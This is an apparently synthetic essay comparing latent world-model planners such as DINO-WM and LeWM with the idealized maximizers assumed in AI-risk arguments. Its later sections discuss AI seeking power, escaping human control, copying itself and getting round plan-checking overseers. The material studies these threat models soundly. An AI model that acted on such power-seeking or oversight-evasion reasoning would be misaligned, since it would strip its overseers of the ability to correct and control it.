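# How strongly latent planners optimize, compared with the ideal maximizer

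## Planning with a learned model of the world

In machine learning, a world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. A program can use it to try out actions in the model before taking any in the world. A latent world model predicts embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that a network computes from an observation such as a camera image, so it doesn't have to generate images of the future. The planner uses the model to search for a good sequence of actions. It proposes many sequences, runs the model to predict where each one leads, and returns a sequence whose predicted end state is close to the goal.

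Much of the current work goes back to "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", a position paper that Yann LeCun published in 2022 as chief AI scientist at Meta. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit it with the idea that planning of this kind is the core of an autonomous machine, and with the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a network learns by predicting the embedding of one view of some data from the embedding of another. According to *World Models and Planning*, a wiki page on JEPA systems, LeCun's machine would act in two modes. In Mode-1, a trained network reacts at once. In Mode-2, the system rolls its world model forward, evaluates the predicted results and optimizes its actions. LeCun also argues that machines of this design can be safe. He co-authored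 the papers behind DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, three Mode-2 systems that other groups now use to study latent planning.

Some well-known arguments about dangerous AI involve a system roughly like this, with a model, an objective and a search for whatever scores best. The conclusion is that the best-scoring outcome will tend to be extreme and harmful, and the assumption is that the search finds it or comes close. An actual latent planner scores a few thousand candidate plans and stops. How far it falls short of the best available plan, and whether the shortfall protects anyone, depend on what happens when the same planner searches harder and on whether today's limits on search will last.

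### The planning problem

A latent world model consists of two networks. The encoder turns an observation $o$ into an embedding $z$, and the predictor takes an embedding and an action $a$ and estimates the next embedding. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes a small model, LeWorldModel (LeWM), whose embedding is 192 numbers. The DINO-WM model, introduced in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan et al., 2024), keeps far more detail. It divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and computes 384 numbers for each, about 75,000 in all.

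The models train on recorded sequences of images and the actions taken between them. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding of the next image and its actual embedding. With this loss alone, an encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same embedding, which would be useless. DINO-WM avoids this by using a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, and keeping it fixed. LeWM trains its own encoder and adds a second loss term that pushes the embeddings toward a spread-out Gaussian distribution. Neither model's training involves a reward or a task.

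The task arrives afterwards, as a picture. A user supplies an image $o_g$ of the desired state, and the encoder turns it into the goal embedding $z_g$. Starting from the current observation $o_0$, the planner then faces this problem:

$$\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$$

The hats mark predictions, and $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps planned ahead. The predictor processes each candidate sequence of actions step by step, and the sequence's predicted cost is the squared distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal embedding. Because this cost depends only on the final embedding, a sequence is not penalized for passing through something undesirable on the way.

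The true cost of a plan is the same distance to $z_g$, measured from the encoding of the actual image after the actions are executed instead of from the model's prediction. The planner cannot compute the true cost while it searches, and the predicted cost can be very different. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures both costs and shows a DINO-WM plan that reaches the goal according to the model but ends on the wrong side of a wall when executed in the simulator.

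Defining a plan as the minimum of a cost is much easier than finding that minimum. Maes and colleagues define the plan as the exact minimizer, but they search for it with the cross-entropy method, a sampling method that, as they note, is not guaranteed to find a global optimum when the cost is non-convex. Terver and colleagues call their own procedure "planning" because that is the common term, but they consider it closer to trajectory optimization, since no theory guarantees that the resulting plan is even feasible.

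### Two rooms and a door

The simplest example is a toy navigation task. A wall with one door divides a flat space into two rooms, and a dot has to get from a point in one room to a point in the other. Zhou and colleagues call their version Wall. Maes and colleagues use a similar task, TwoRoom, from earlier work by Sobal and colleagues. Each action is two numbers, one for each axis of the plane.

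The two versions differ in their recordings and in how goals are chosen. Wall's recordings are 1,920 trajectories of 50 steps with random actions. TwoRoom's are 10,000 episodes in which a noisy hand-written rule steers the agent through the door and then toward the target. Wall's goals are random positions, whereas TwoRoom takes its start and goal from the same recorded episode, 25 steps apart, which guarantees that some sequence of actions connects them.

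The door makes the task interesting because a working plan may have to start by moving away from the goal. Suppose the dot sits just left of the wall and the goal is directly opposite, just to the right. The dot must first move along the wall toward the opening, which takes it farther from the goal. A search that accepts only changes that bring the dot closer will press it against the wall and leave it there. Terver and colleagues therefore count Wall among the tasks that need non-greedy planning. The executed path also shows whether the dot went through the door, so it is easy to tell a plan that works from one that works only inside the model.

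### Horizon and replanning

DINO-WM and LeWM predict in blocks. Five consecutive actions enter the predictor together and one embedding comes out, so a horizon of five blocks covers 25 actions in the environment. A longer horizon would let the planner see further, but each prediction becomes the input to the next, and errors accumulate. Terver and colleagues derive a bound. If the predictor is wrong by at most $\delta$ when it starts from a real embedding, and if it magnifies differences between its inputs by at most a factor $\Lambda \neq 1$, then the error after $H$ steps is at most

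$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}.$$

With $\Lambda = 1.5$, the worst-case error is about 13 times $\delta$ after five steps and about 113 times $\delta$ after ten. Actual errors can grow far more slowly. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) rolled a reproduction of LeWM forward on TwoRoom recordings and compared its error with the error from assuming that nothing moves. The model's error was 0.09 times that baseline after 25 actions and only 0.19 times after 75. On that task, at least, the predictor could support a longer horizon than the planner uses.

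Replanning is the usual remedy for errors in a plan. The system executes only the first part of the plan, observes the result and searches again from there. Control engineers call this model predictive control, or receding-horizon control. On the Wall task, Zhou and colleagues report that DINO-WM succeeds on 74% of problems when it executes a single plan to the end, and on 96% when it replans. In a maze, replanning raises success from 80% to 98%.

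Systems vary a good deal in how often they replan. Maes and colleagues let LeWM carry out all 25 actions in a plan before it searches again, and on TwoRoom they allow 50 actions in total, enough for two plans. JEPA-WM, the model family that Terver and colleagues study, replans only on Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. On other tasks, it plans once and doesn't revise the plan.

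Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, point out that a planner's success rate depends on the model's score, the search and the replanning together. In their maze experiment, replanning raised JEPA-WM's success rate from 77.1% to 91.0% of 144 episodes, with the model and the size of each search unchanged. A planner can therefore succeed often even if none of its searches comes close to the optimum.

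### Searching at decision time or training a policy in advance

The main alternative to planning is a policy, a network that maps an observation, and perhaps a goal, directly to an action. Reinforcement learning and imitation learning both produce policies. All the optimization happens during training, and the network runs once per decision.

Zhou and colleagues object that such a policy must contain, by the end of training, the solution to every task it will meet, and that nobody can prepare solutions for all possible tasks and environments. A world model only has to predict how things move, so a new goal image defines a new planning problem and requires no retraining. To test this, they trained a DINO-WM model on many different layouts of the two rooms. It reached 82% of its goals when the wall and the door were both in positions absent from its training data. That is lower than the 96%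 on a fixed layout, but well above most of the other world models they tried.

Planning by search takes time. With DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor to search only 1,000 candidates. LeWM plans in under a second, mainly because it represents an image with about 200 times fewer tokens, the units that the predictor processes. A policy, a network trained in advance to choose actions without a search, is faster still. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) replaces the search over LeWM with such a network and reports that it is 104 to 130 times faster per call than the cross-entropy method. The network also had the highest success rate in every setting of the comparison, although the planners used their library's default parameters and might have done better with tuning.

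An engineer can also change the strength of the optimization more easily in a planner than in a policy. Making a policy better at its task generally means retraining it, whereas a planner's search budget (the number of candidates it scores in one call) is a configuration setting that anyone with more computing power can raise without changing the model.

### What the released planners search

The released planner for Wall and TwoRoom uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random candidate sequences, keeps the best and draws the next batch near them. In each of 30 rounds, it scores 300 sequences and keeps the best 30. Each planning call therefore scores 9,000 sequences and, because each sequence has five blocks, takes 45,000 predictor steps.

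A plan on these tasks has five blocks of five actions, with two numbers per action, for a total of 50 numbers. This total assumes that the actions within a block can differ. Terver and colleagues explain that DINO-WM joins the actions in a block into one longer vector, and Singh reports that the original LeWM pipeline uses vectors of ten numbers, so five blocks give 50. Singh also describes a planner that chooses a single two-dimensional action and holds it for five steps, so a plan would have only ten numbers.

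If each of a plan's fifty numbers could take only two values, there would be $2^{50}$ possible plans, about a million billion, and the planner scores only 9,000. This comparison overstates the difficulty, because similar plans tend to have similar scores and later rounds concentrate their samples where earlier rounds did well. Still, the planner cannot cover the space, so it depends on where it places its samples.

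The table gives the settings for four models. V-JEPA 2-AC is a Meta model for controlling a robot arm. A dash marks a value not specified here.

| Model | Optimizer | Samples per round | Rounds | Horizon | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Cross-entropy method | 300 | 30; 10 on Wall with replanning | 25 actions | 53 s for a smaller search (100 samples, 10 rounds) |
| LeWM | Cross-entropy method | 300 | 30 | 25 actions | Under 1 s |
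| JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy method | 300 | 30 | 30 actions | — |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Cross-entropy method | — | — | Greedy, toward intermediate goal images | — |

Some of the round counts in the table vary by source or experimental setup. Maes and colleagues give 30 in their description of the method, but their implementation notes give 30 only for Push-T, a block-pushing task, and 10 for the other environments, including TwoRoom. Singh ran the released planner and reports 30, as do Tian and colleagues. The DINO-WM row has two figures because the released Wall protocol cuts each search to 10 rounds when the system may replan, as Tian and colleagues note. The JEPA-WM row follows Zhang and Li, who worked from the released settings for simulated tasks; Terver and colleagues used 15 rounds on recordings of a real robot arm. V-JEPA 2-AC searches over four numbers per action, three for the gripper's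 movement and one for how far it closes, and caps the size of every action it samples.

There is little evidence that anyone chose 300 candidates and 30 rounds because they bring a plan close to the optimum. Maes and colleagues took their configuration from DINO-WM, and newer work uses the same budget. *Zhengrong* (2026), a world model for visual planning, also scores 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and *Skill-JEPA* (2026) allows every planner in its comparison 9,000 model evaluations per replanning step.

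## What arguments about extreme outcomes assume about the optimizer

The best-known arguments that a goal-directed machine would do extreme and harmful things predate latent planners and concern machines far more capable than a search over 9,000 candidate plans. In all of them, the written objective omits or misstates something people care about. The assumption that the search comes close to the best score is often stated in only a word or two, such as "maximize" or "optimal". Some of the arguments depend entirely on this assumption, while others hold without it.

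### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves the goal its programmers wrote down in a way they would never have accepted. A summary published by the think tank IEET gives his main example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile. The programmers imagine that it will tell jokes, but it could instead paralyze everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make people happy could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers.

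The argument has four premises:

1. Some plans achieve the written goal in ways that the programmers did not foresee and would reject.
2. At least one of those plans scores better than the plans the programmers had in mind.
3. The AI can find such a plan and carry it out.
4. The AI chooses between plans by their scores alone.

Bostrom writes that if an action "will maximally realize the AI's final goal, the AI will take it". Read literally, this describes an exact maximizer, but the premises require only that the AI find one perverse plan that outscores the ordinary plans it has also found, even if it never considers many better ones. How much search it takes to find such a plan depends on how rare perverse plans are among the candidates.

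For today's latent planners, premise 3 is the one that fails. A planner that chooses 25 moves for a dot in a two-room world has no action that could affect a person. Its limited actions would keep people safe even if its search were perfect, so its safety is not evidence that weak search is safe.

### Extremes at the edge of the solution space

In the wiki entry *Edge instantiation* (last edited in 2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that for most objectives people might try to write down or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space and looks bizarre to a human. Bill Hibbard had suggested training AIs to recognize smiles from pictures and giving them the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. The objective rewards the number of faces regardless of size, and smaller faces leave room for more.

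Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, describes the same mechanism in general terms. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The qualifier "often" is needed because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only when changing it frees something that raises the score. In the smile example, if the size of a face had no effect on how many faces could exist, maximizing their number would leave the size unchanged.

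Both of these are claims about where the maximum lies, so they predict a real system's behavior only if it gets close to the maximum. Yudkowsky accepts this and describes the problem as much less severe for agents that are not advanced, but also warns that an agent's behavior could change as it becomes more capable. An AI with few options might make people smile by making them happy, and its designers would see everything going well. If it later gained the ability to search a wider space, it could switch to something extreme while keeping the same objective. If that is right, good behavior by a weak planner is little evidence of what a stronger one would do with the same objective.

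Asking for an adequate plan doesn't necessarily prevent extreme outcomes. Suppose an AI must fill a cauldron and accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.999. Adding four buckets of water and shutting down meets that standard, but so does flooding the building. Yudkowsky points out that the AI could still choose the flood if one stage of its reasoning optimizes hard for something else, such as minimizing disk space. This version of the argument assumes a strong optimizer somewhere in the system, though the system as a whole can stop well short of the best score.

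### A reservoir shared by a farm and a village

An example shows how close to the maximum score an optimizer has to come to produce an extreme outcome. A reservoir holds 100 units of water. A farm receives $w$ units and a village receives $v$, with $w + v \le 100$. People need both food and drinking water, and the value of the outcome to them is $\sqrt{wv}$. This value peaks at 50 when the farm and the village each get half the water, and it is zero if either gets none. The objective given to the optimizer counts only the farm's water, so the maximum score is 100, which requires leaving the village with none.

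| Share of the attainable score | Farm's water | Village's water | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 30 |
| 99% | 99 | 0 to 1 | 0 to about 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At half the attainable score, the outcome can be the best or the worst possible for people, because the objective doesn't depend on whether the other 50 units reach the village or drain into the sand. Only a score of 100% guarantees that the village gets nothing. Near-optimal maximization therefore makes an extreme outcome necessary, when at lower scores it is only possible. A lower score leaves room for a good outcome, but something else has to bring it about.

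Harm can become certain at scores well below 100%. If the villagers need 20 units to survive, every plan that scores above 80% kills them.

The harm also depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose the constraint were $w^2 + v^2 \le 100^2$, so that the farm's first units took little from the village and its last units took a great deal. A plan at 90% of the attainable score could then leave the village with 44 units, and people would get 89% of the best possible value. At 99%, the village could still have 14 units, all of which it would lose in the last percent. We can therefore infer little about harm from the fact that a planner reaches 90% of the optimum unless we also know how the omitted variables change as the score rises.

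### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes eventually trade off against one another. Each attribute $k$ also has a floor $b_k$ below which it cannot fall. A robot continuously changes the state $s$ of the world to raise a proxy objective $\tilde U$, which depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes.

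The assumption about the optimizer is explicit, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it complete optimization:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \tilde U(s^{(t)}) = \sup_{s \in \mathcal S} \tilde U(s)$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of feasible states. This means the robot's score eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best attainable score, or grows without limit if attainable scores have no upper bound.

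Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state under such a robot, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This would improve the score, so the state was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

An attribute's floor might be tolerable, but a second theorem gives conditions under which the result is bad. The main condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact for every $u$.) Under that condition, for any level of utility, however low, complete optimization of an incomplete proxy will reduce the human's utility to that level or below if the floor of an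 omitted attribute is low enough. The condition holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less, relative to its resource cost, as the human gets more of it, and the utility and the constraint meet some technical restrictions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this happens whatever algorithm the robot uses. The result is this general because the complete optimization assumption concerns only where the process ends up. The theorem therefore applies to any algorithm that approaches the best score, but not to algorithms that stop early.

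Optimizing an incomplete objective can raise utility before lowering it. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to optimize only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Whichever pair of attributes serves as the proxy, users eventually end up worse off than at the start.

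They also prove that a limited amount of optimization can be beneficial. If the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, there is a region around the starting state in which any increase in the proxy also increases the human's utility. This guarantee requires an efficient robot, meaning one that sacrifices no more of the omitted attributes than its gain requires. An inefficient robot could destroy much that is valuable for a tiny improvement in its score, and with the worst such robot, the human's best option is to switch it off immediately. A weak optimizer can also be inefficient. In the reservoir example, a plan with half the attainable score can waste all of the village's water.

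### Three different best plans

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the robot acts directly on the world, and Bostrom's AI succeeds at what it was told to do. A latent planner can only choose among predictions. This makes it necessary to distinguish three optima, which discussions of "the optimal plan" tend to merge:

- The best plan for people is the one whose actual result they would prefer, all things considered.
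- The best plan for the objective is the one with the lowest true cost, measured after execution.
- The best plan in the model is the one with the lowest predicted cost.

Suppose a robot arm's goal is an image of a cup on a shelf. The best plan for people puts the cup on the shelf without breaking anything. The plan that scores best on the objective might match the image exactly but knock over a vase hidden from the camera. The plan that the model predicts will score best might be one where it predicts the arm will lift the cup, but the cup would actually slip.

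The classical arguments concern the gap between the best plan for people and the best plan for the objective. They assume that the AI understands the world well enough to carry out the plan it chooses. A latent planner's search responds only to predicted cost, so more search takes it toward the best plan according to its model. Where the model is wrong, that plan may simply fail, as when the DINO-WM plan that was supposed to cross a wall ended on the wrong side. A failed plan can also do damage, but the catastrophe Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe comes from a system that pursues the wrong objective very successfully.

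That catastrophe therefore requires both a search that gets close to the optimum and a model that is accurate there. So a better world model can bring a planner closer to the situation in the classical arguments, even if the search stays the same.

This distinction applies to errors in a latent world model. Predictor errors make the predicted cost differ from the true cost. Encoder errors are harder to notice, because the true cost is also computed with the encoder. If the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to an upright cup and a cracked one, a plan that cracks the cup has a low true cost, and measuring that cost after execution won't reveal the problem.

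### When the best possible cost is zero

There could always be one more of Yudkowsky's smiley faces, but the distance to a goal embedding can't fall below zero. A planner that has reached zero gains nothing by doing more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't directly cover such an objective, because they assume a proxy that keeps increasing with each attribute it includes.

In the reservoir example, a cost of this kind might be $(w - 50)^2$, which is lowest when the farm gets exactly 50 units. A perfect optimizer then delivers 50, and the village can have the other 50. Taking more water from the village would raise the cost, so even the exact optimum doesn't force the omitted variable to an extreme.

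Another advantage of a goal image is that it specifies much more at once than a goal like "make people smile". If the image shows an intact vase, breaking the vase increases the planner's cost, provided the encoder registers the difference, so the designer doesn't have to think of vases beforehand. Extreme outcomes can still arise in several ways.

Extreme outcomes can come from side effects that the planner's cost ignores. The cost leaves out what happens on the way to the final embedding, everything outside the frame, and everything after the horizon. A goal image can also specify too much. If it shows an empty room and a person has since walked in, the person's presence adds to the cost, and a planner that could get them out would lower its cost by doing so.

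Bad outcomes can also come from ties. Many plans may have zero or nearly zero cost, and the cost function doesn't distinguish the harmless ones from the rest. The choice then depends on where the search started, which plan it found first, or what else the designers added to the score. Yudkowsky's example of minimizing disk space concerns this kind of hidden preference. Neither ties nor ignored side effects require an especially strong search. For example, a weak planner can break a vase if its cost function leaves the vase out.

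The remaining route to an extreme outcome is trying to reduce a small chance of failure to zero, and here the strength of the search is critical. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that gets a score of 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The AI can't score above 1, but it can still raise its probability of success. It might go from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. Bostrom makes the same argument about an AI told to make a million paperclips. It can never be entirely certain that it has made them all, so it has a reason to keep making more. Bostrom doesn't think a probability threshold of, say, 95% solves the problem, because the AI might reach it in some way that no human would have chosen.

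These arguments apply to an AI that maximizes the probability of success. DINO-WM and LeWM don't compute that probability. Their predictors produce a single embedding for each step, so adding precautions to a plan that is already predicted to succeed doesn't improve its score. A stronger search could still slightly reduce the predicted distance to the goal, but it couldn't do much to the world within a horizon of 25 simulated actions. Later systems may differ. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a summary of LeCun's 2022 paper, notes that LeCun wants world models to represent uncertainty about the future. A planner built on such a model could have a probability of failure to reduce.

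### An argument that replaces optimality

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain fully observable environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that seek power, in the sense of staying alive and keeping options open. The theorem concerns optimal policies, so someone could object that real systems are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that changing the objective can redirect the system from one set of outcomes to another.

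Their example is a simplified Pac-Man in which the player either dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An exact maximizer chooses death in the two that give death a 10 and survives in the other four. It survives more often because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that this tendency also holds for other decision rules. These include making good outcomes more probable without always choosing the best, picking at random among outcomes above a threshold, quantilizing (picking at random from a top fraction of the options), and even minimizing utility.

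One rule on their list resembles a very simple planner. It draws $k$ outcomes at random, each equally likely, and takes the best. With two draws, the probability of survival is 4/9 if death has the highest utility, 6/9 if death is in the middle and 8/9 if it has the lowest. Survival is therefore the more likely result in four of the six orders, as it is for the perfect maximizer, although considering only two candidates makes each decision less reliable.

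A planner's weakness can still block the argument in another way. The rule above draws outcomes, but a real planner draws sequences of actions, so it may almost never reach an outcome that requires a long, precise sequence. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room. It isn't retargetable toward collecting items elsewhere, because no reward for doing so can get it out of that room. Turner and Tadepalli gave the same reason in 2022 for why training agents was not yet dangerous, saying the agents couldn't learn the complex behavior needed to resist their designers.

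The arguments thus now assume competence rather than optimality. The system must be able to reach outcomes that involve power, and changing its objective must be able to direct it to them. Latent planners are retargetable by design, since a new goal image redirects them, but only among outcomes they can find within their planning horizon.

### LeCun's case for safety and Byrnes's reply

LeCun draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of architecture, which he calls objective-driven AI. He considers such an AI controllable because its designers write down what it minimizes, and everything it does follows from that. In the 2022 paper, an important part of the cost that the planner minimizes is hard-wired. Training can't change this part, and LeCun wants it protected from outside changes too, to prevent a drift toward bad behavior. It would contain drives comparable to hunger, pain and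 curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain, and it could also include safety guardrails. A separate module would adjust the weights of the drives for different tasks.

The design also has an advantage, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*. The system makes an explicit plan before it acts, so an overseer who can interpret the predicted states could check them for catastrophes and stop the plan. But a powerful enough agent might learn to get around such checks, according to the same post. For a latent planner, the overseer would also need a way to read the embeddings.

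LeCun's argument also assumes that the search is strong enough to find a safe plan when one exists. Suppose a guardrail adds a large penalty to any plan in which a robot arm is predicted to hit someone. An ideal search avoids such plans whenever a safe one is available. A weak search may find only plans that hit someone, and then it returns one of them. Designers can fix this by having the system refuse any plan that violates the guardrail, however well it scores otherwise. This works at any search strength, but only if the model predicts the collision.

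In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that a cost function like the one LeCun sketches would probably produce an AI motivated to escape human control. Some of his premises require considerably more search than others.

The first part of the reply is about hunger, pain and curiosity. An AI that must keep its battery charged, and recognizes that people might not recharge it, has a reason to persuade them to do so or to secure its own power supply. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not solve the problem, because the AI may need curiosity to work at all and because nearly any ambitious goal, even designing a better solar cell, gives similar reasons to acquire power. For this argument to hold, the planner must be able to predict how people will react and must consider plans for influencing them.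 It needs a broad model and a long horizon, but it doesn't have to come close to the optimum. It only has to find a plan for gaining control that scores better than its other candidates.

LeCun doesn't specify how to build the social drives meant to make the AI kind, so Byrnes proposes a way. People rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy or praising the AI, and a network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them constant heroin so that they praise it deliriously. This horrible situation could get full marks on every question, and therefore the maximum score. Search strength matters more here than in the battery example, because ordinary pleasant company would presumably score fairly well too, so a planner that stopped at 80% of the maximum might never resort to drugging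 people.

Byrnes's most technical premise depends on the AI searching for plans. The network that scores kindness and the critic, which predicts a plan's future cost, both have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training data. If the AI chose plans at random, it would run into their mistakes only occasionally, but a search for low cost selects plans that these networks rate too highly. Because of errors in the kindness score, the plan that best meets the objective differs from the one that is best for people. Errors in the critic add a second gap, between the plan the model rates best and the one that best meets the objective. Neither problem requires near-optimal maximization, since a planner can come across a serious error long before it finds the optimum. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing plans that are too unusual, but expects that the obvious versions would also cripple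 the AI's ability to learn and invent.

Byrnes's central claim is that nobody knows how to write a cost function that would make a highly capable AI kind or controllable. That claim doesn't depend on search, but the resulting danger depends on the AI's capability. Byrnes is explicitly concerned with AI that can do scientific research at a human level, and current latent planners are far from that.

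A commenter objected that in LeCun's design the cost module receives the world model's internal variables instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that both problems would remain, although the one with the kindness score might become less severe. He added that labeling could become much harder because people would have to rate variables they can't interpret. DINO-WM and LeWM avoid labeling only because a picture can show the goals of their tasks, such as a dot in a particular place, and it is hard to see what picture would specify kindness.

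## How to measure the strength of a search

The classical arguments require a search that gets close to the best score, and the newer ones require a search competent enough to reach particular outcomes. To check whether a planner that scores 9,000 candidates meets either requirement, we need to measure how strong its search is. Researchers use at least four measures, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same search: optimization power in bits, the KL divergence from a base distribution, the gap to the best attainable score, and the search budget.

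### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring an optimizer by how small a target it hits. The measure uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the optimizer's preferences as the outcome it achieved. The base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction is the optimization power in bits. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the optimizer has exerted 10 bits.

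The same definition works for plans. Let $p$ be the base distribution, meaning the distribution over plans from which the search starts, and let $\hat c(a)$ be the predicted cost of plan $a$. The optimization power of a planner that returns $a$ is then

$$\mathrm{OP}(a) = -\log_2 \Pr_{a' \sim p}\big[\hat c(a') \le \hat c(a)\big].$$

This measure depends only on the order of the plans. If three equally likely plans have costs of 0, 1 and 100, the middle one gets 0.58 bits, and it would still get 0.58 if its cost were 99. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looked for a version that takes the size of the differences into account. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists properties that such a version should have, such as staying the same when someone rescales the utilities and being zero when expected utility doesn't change. Any measure with a certain six of these properties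 is little more than expected utility on a standardized scale, so a more interesting measure must lack at least one of them.

Optimization power also doesn't depend on effort. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the output must be an MP3 file of a nice song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone trying random strings.

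Another comment on the post, which matters more for safety, is that a low number of bits is compatible with an enormous effect on the world. An AI that only wants a coin not to land heads can exert at most about one bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) to power its search for any sign that the coin survived.

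### Divergence from the base distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the base distribution $p$ with the distribution $q$ of the plans that the search returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim q}\left[\ln \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\right].$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses this divergence to measure how much optimization a procedure has done. If a search draws plans until one falls in some target set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under $p$. This agrees with Yudkowsky's measure in bits when the target set is "every plan at least this good".

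KL counts every change to the distribution, including useless ones, so it can overstate the strength of a search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against a learned score. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than picking the best of several samples, both to reach a good result and to overshoot it. They concluded that KL gives clean trends for any one method but should not be used to compare methods. *Optimisation Measures* describes a fix by Scott Garrabrant, which counts only the smallest divergence needed to do at least as well as the search did, and so excludes useless changes.

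KL is also an average, so a low KL can hide a large increase in the probability of a rare plan. If a plan has a base probability of one in a million, a search with a total divergence of only 1 nat can still return it in about 9.5% of runs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves more generally that, under a fixed KL budget, the largest possible probability of a rare action with base probability $\delta$ shrinks only like $1/\ln(1/\delta)$. A budget of 1 on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare choices more heavily, would limit the same plan to about 0.1% of runs.

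### The best of N random plans

The simplest search, called best-of-$N$ sampling, draws $N$ plans independently from the base distribution and returns the one that scores best. Both measures have exact formulas for this method.

Give each plan a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a random plan is at least as good. If plans never tie, the rank of a random plan is uniform: a tenth of all plans rank in the best tenth, and so on. The best of $N$ has a rank above $u$ only if all $N$ plans do, which happens with probability $(1-u)^N$. The expected rank is the integral of this probability:

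$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \int_0^1 (1-u)^N \, du = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

The rank of the best plan has density $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, compared with 1 for a random plan. Since the selection depends only on rank, the divergence between the two distributions of plans equals the divergence between the two distributions of ranks:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N(1-u)^{N-1} \ln\!\left[N(1-u)^{N-1}\right] du = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln(1-u)] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

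The last step holds because $\ln(1-u)$ averages $-1/N$ under that density.

For $N = 9{,}000$, the expected rank is one in 9,001, or 13.1 bits. The KL divergence is lower, at 8.1 nats (11.7 bits), because about 37% of the time the best of 9,000 plans isn't in the top 1/9,000 of the distribution. With the distributions reversed, a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a divergence of $p$ from $q$ of about 8,990 nats.

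Doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021) makes this point about hiring. Finding someone who meets $k$ bits of requirements takes about $2^k$ candidates, so testing everyone on Earth provides about 34 bits. The released planner for Wall and TwoRoom samples each later round near the best plans so far, so its 9,000 candidates can provide far more than the 13 bits they would provide in a single round.

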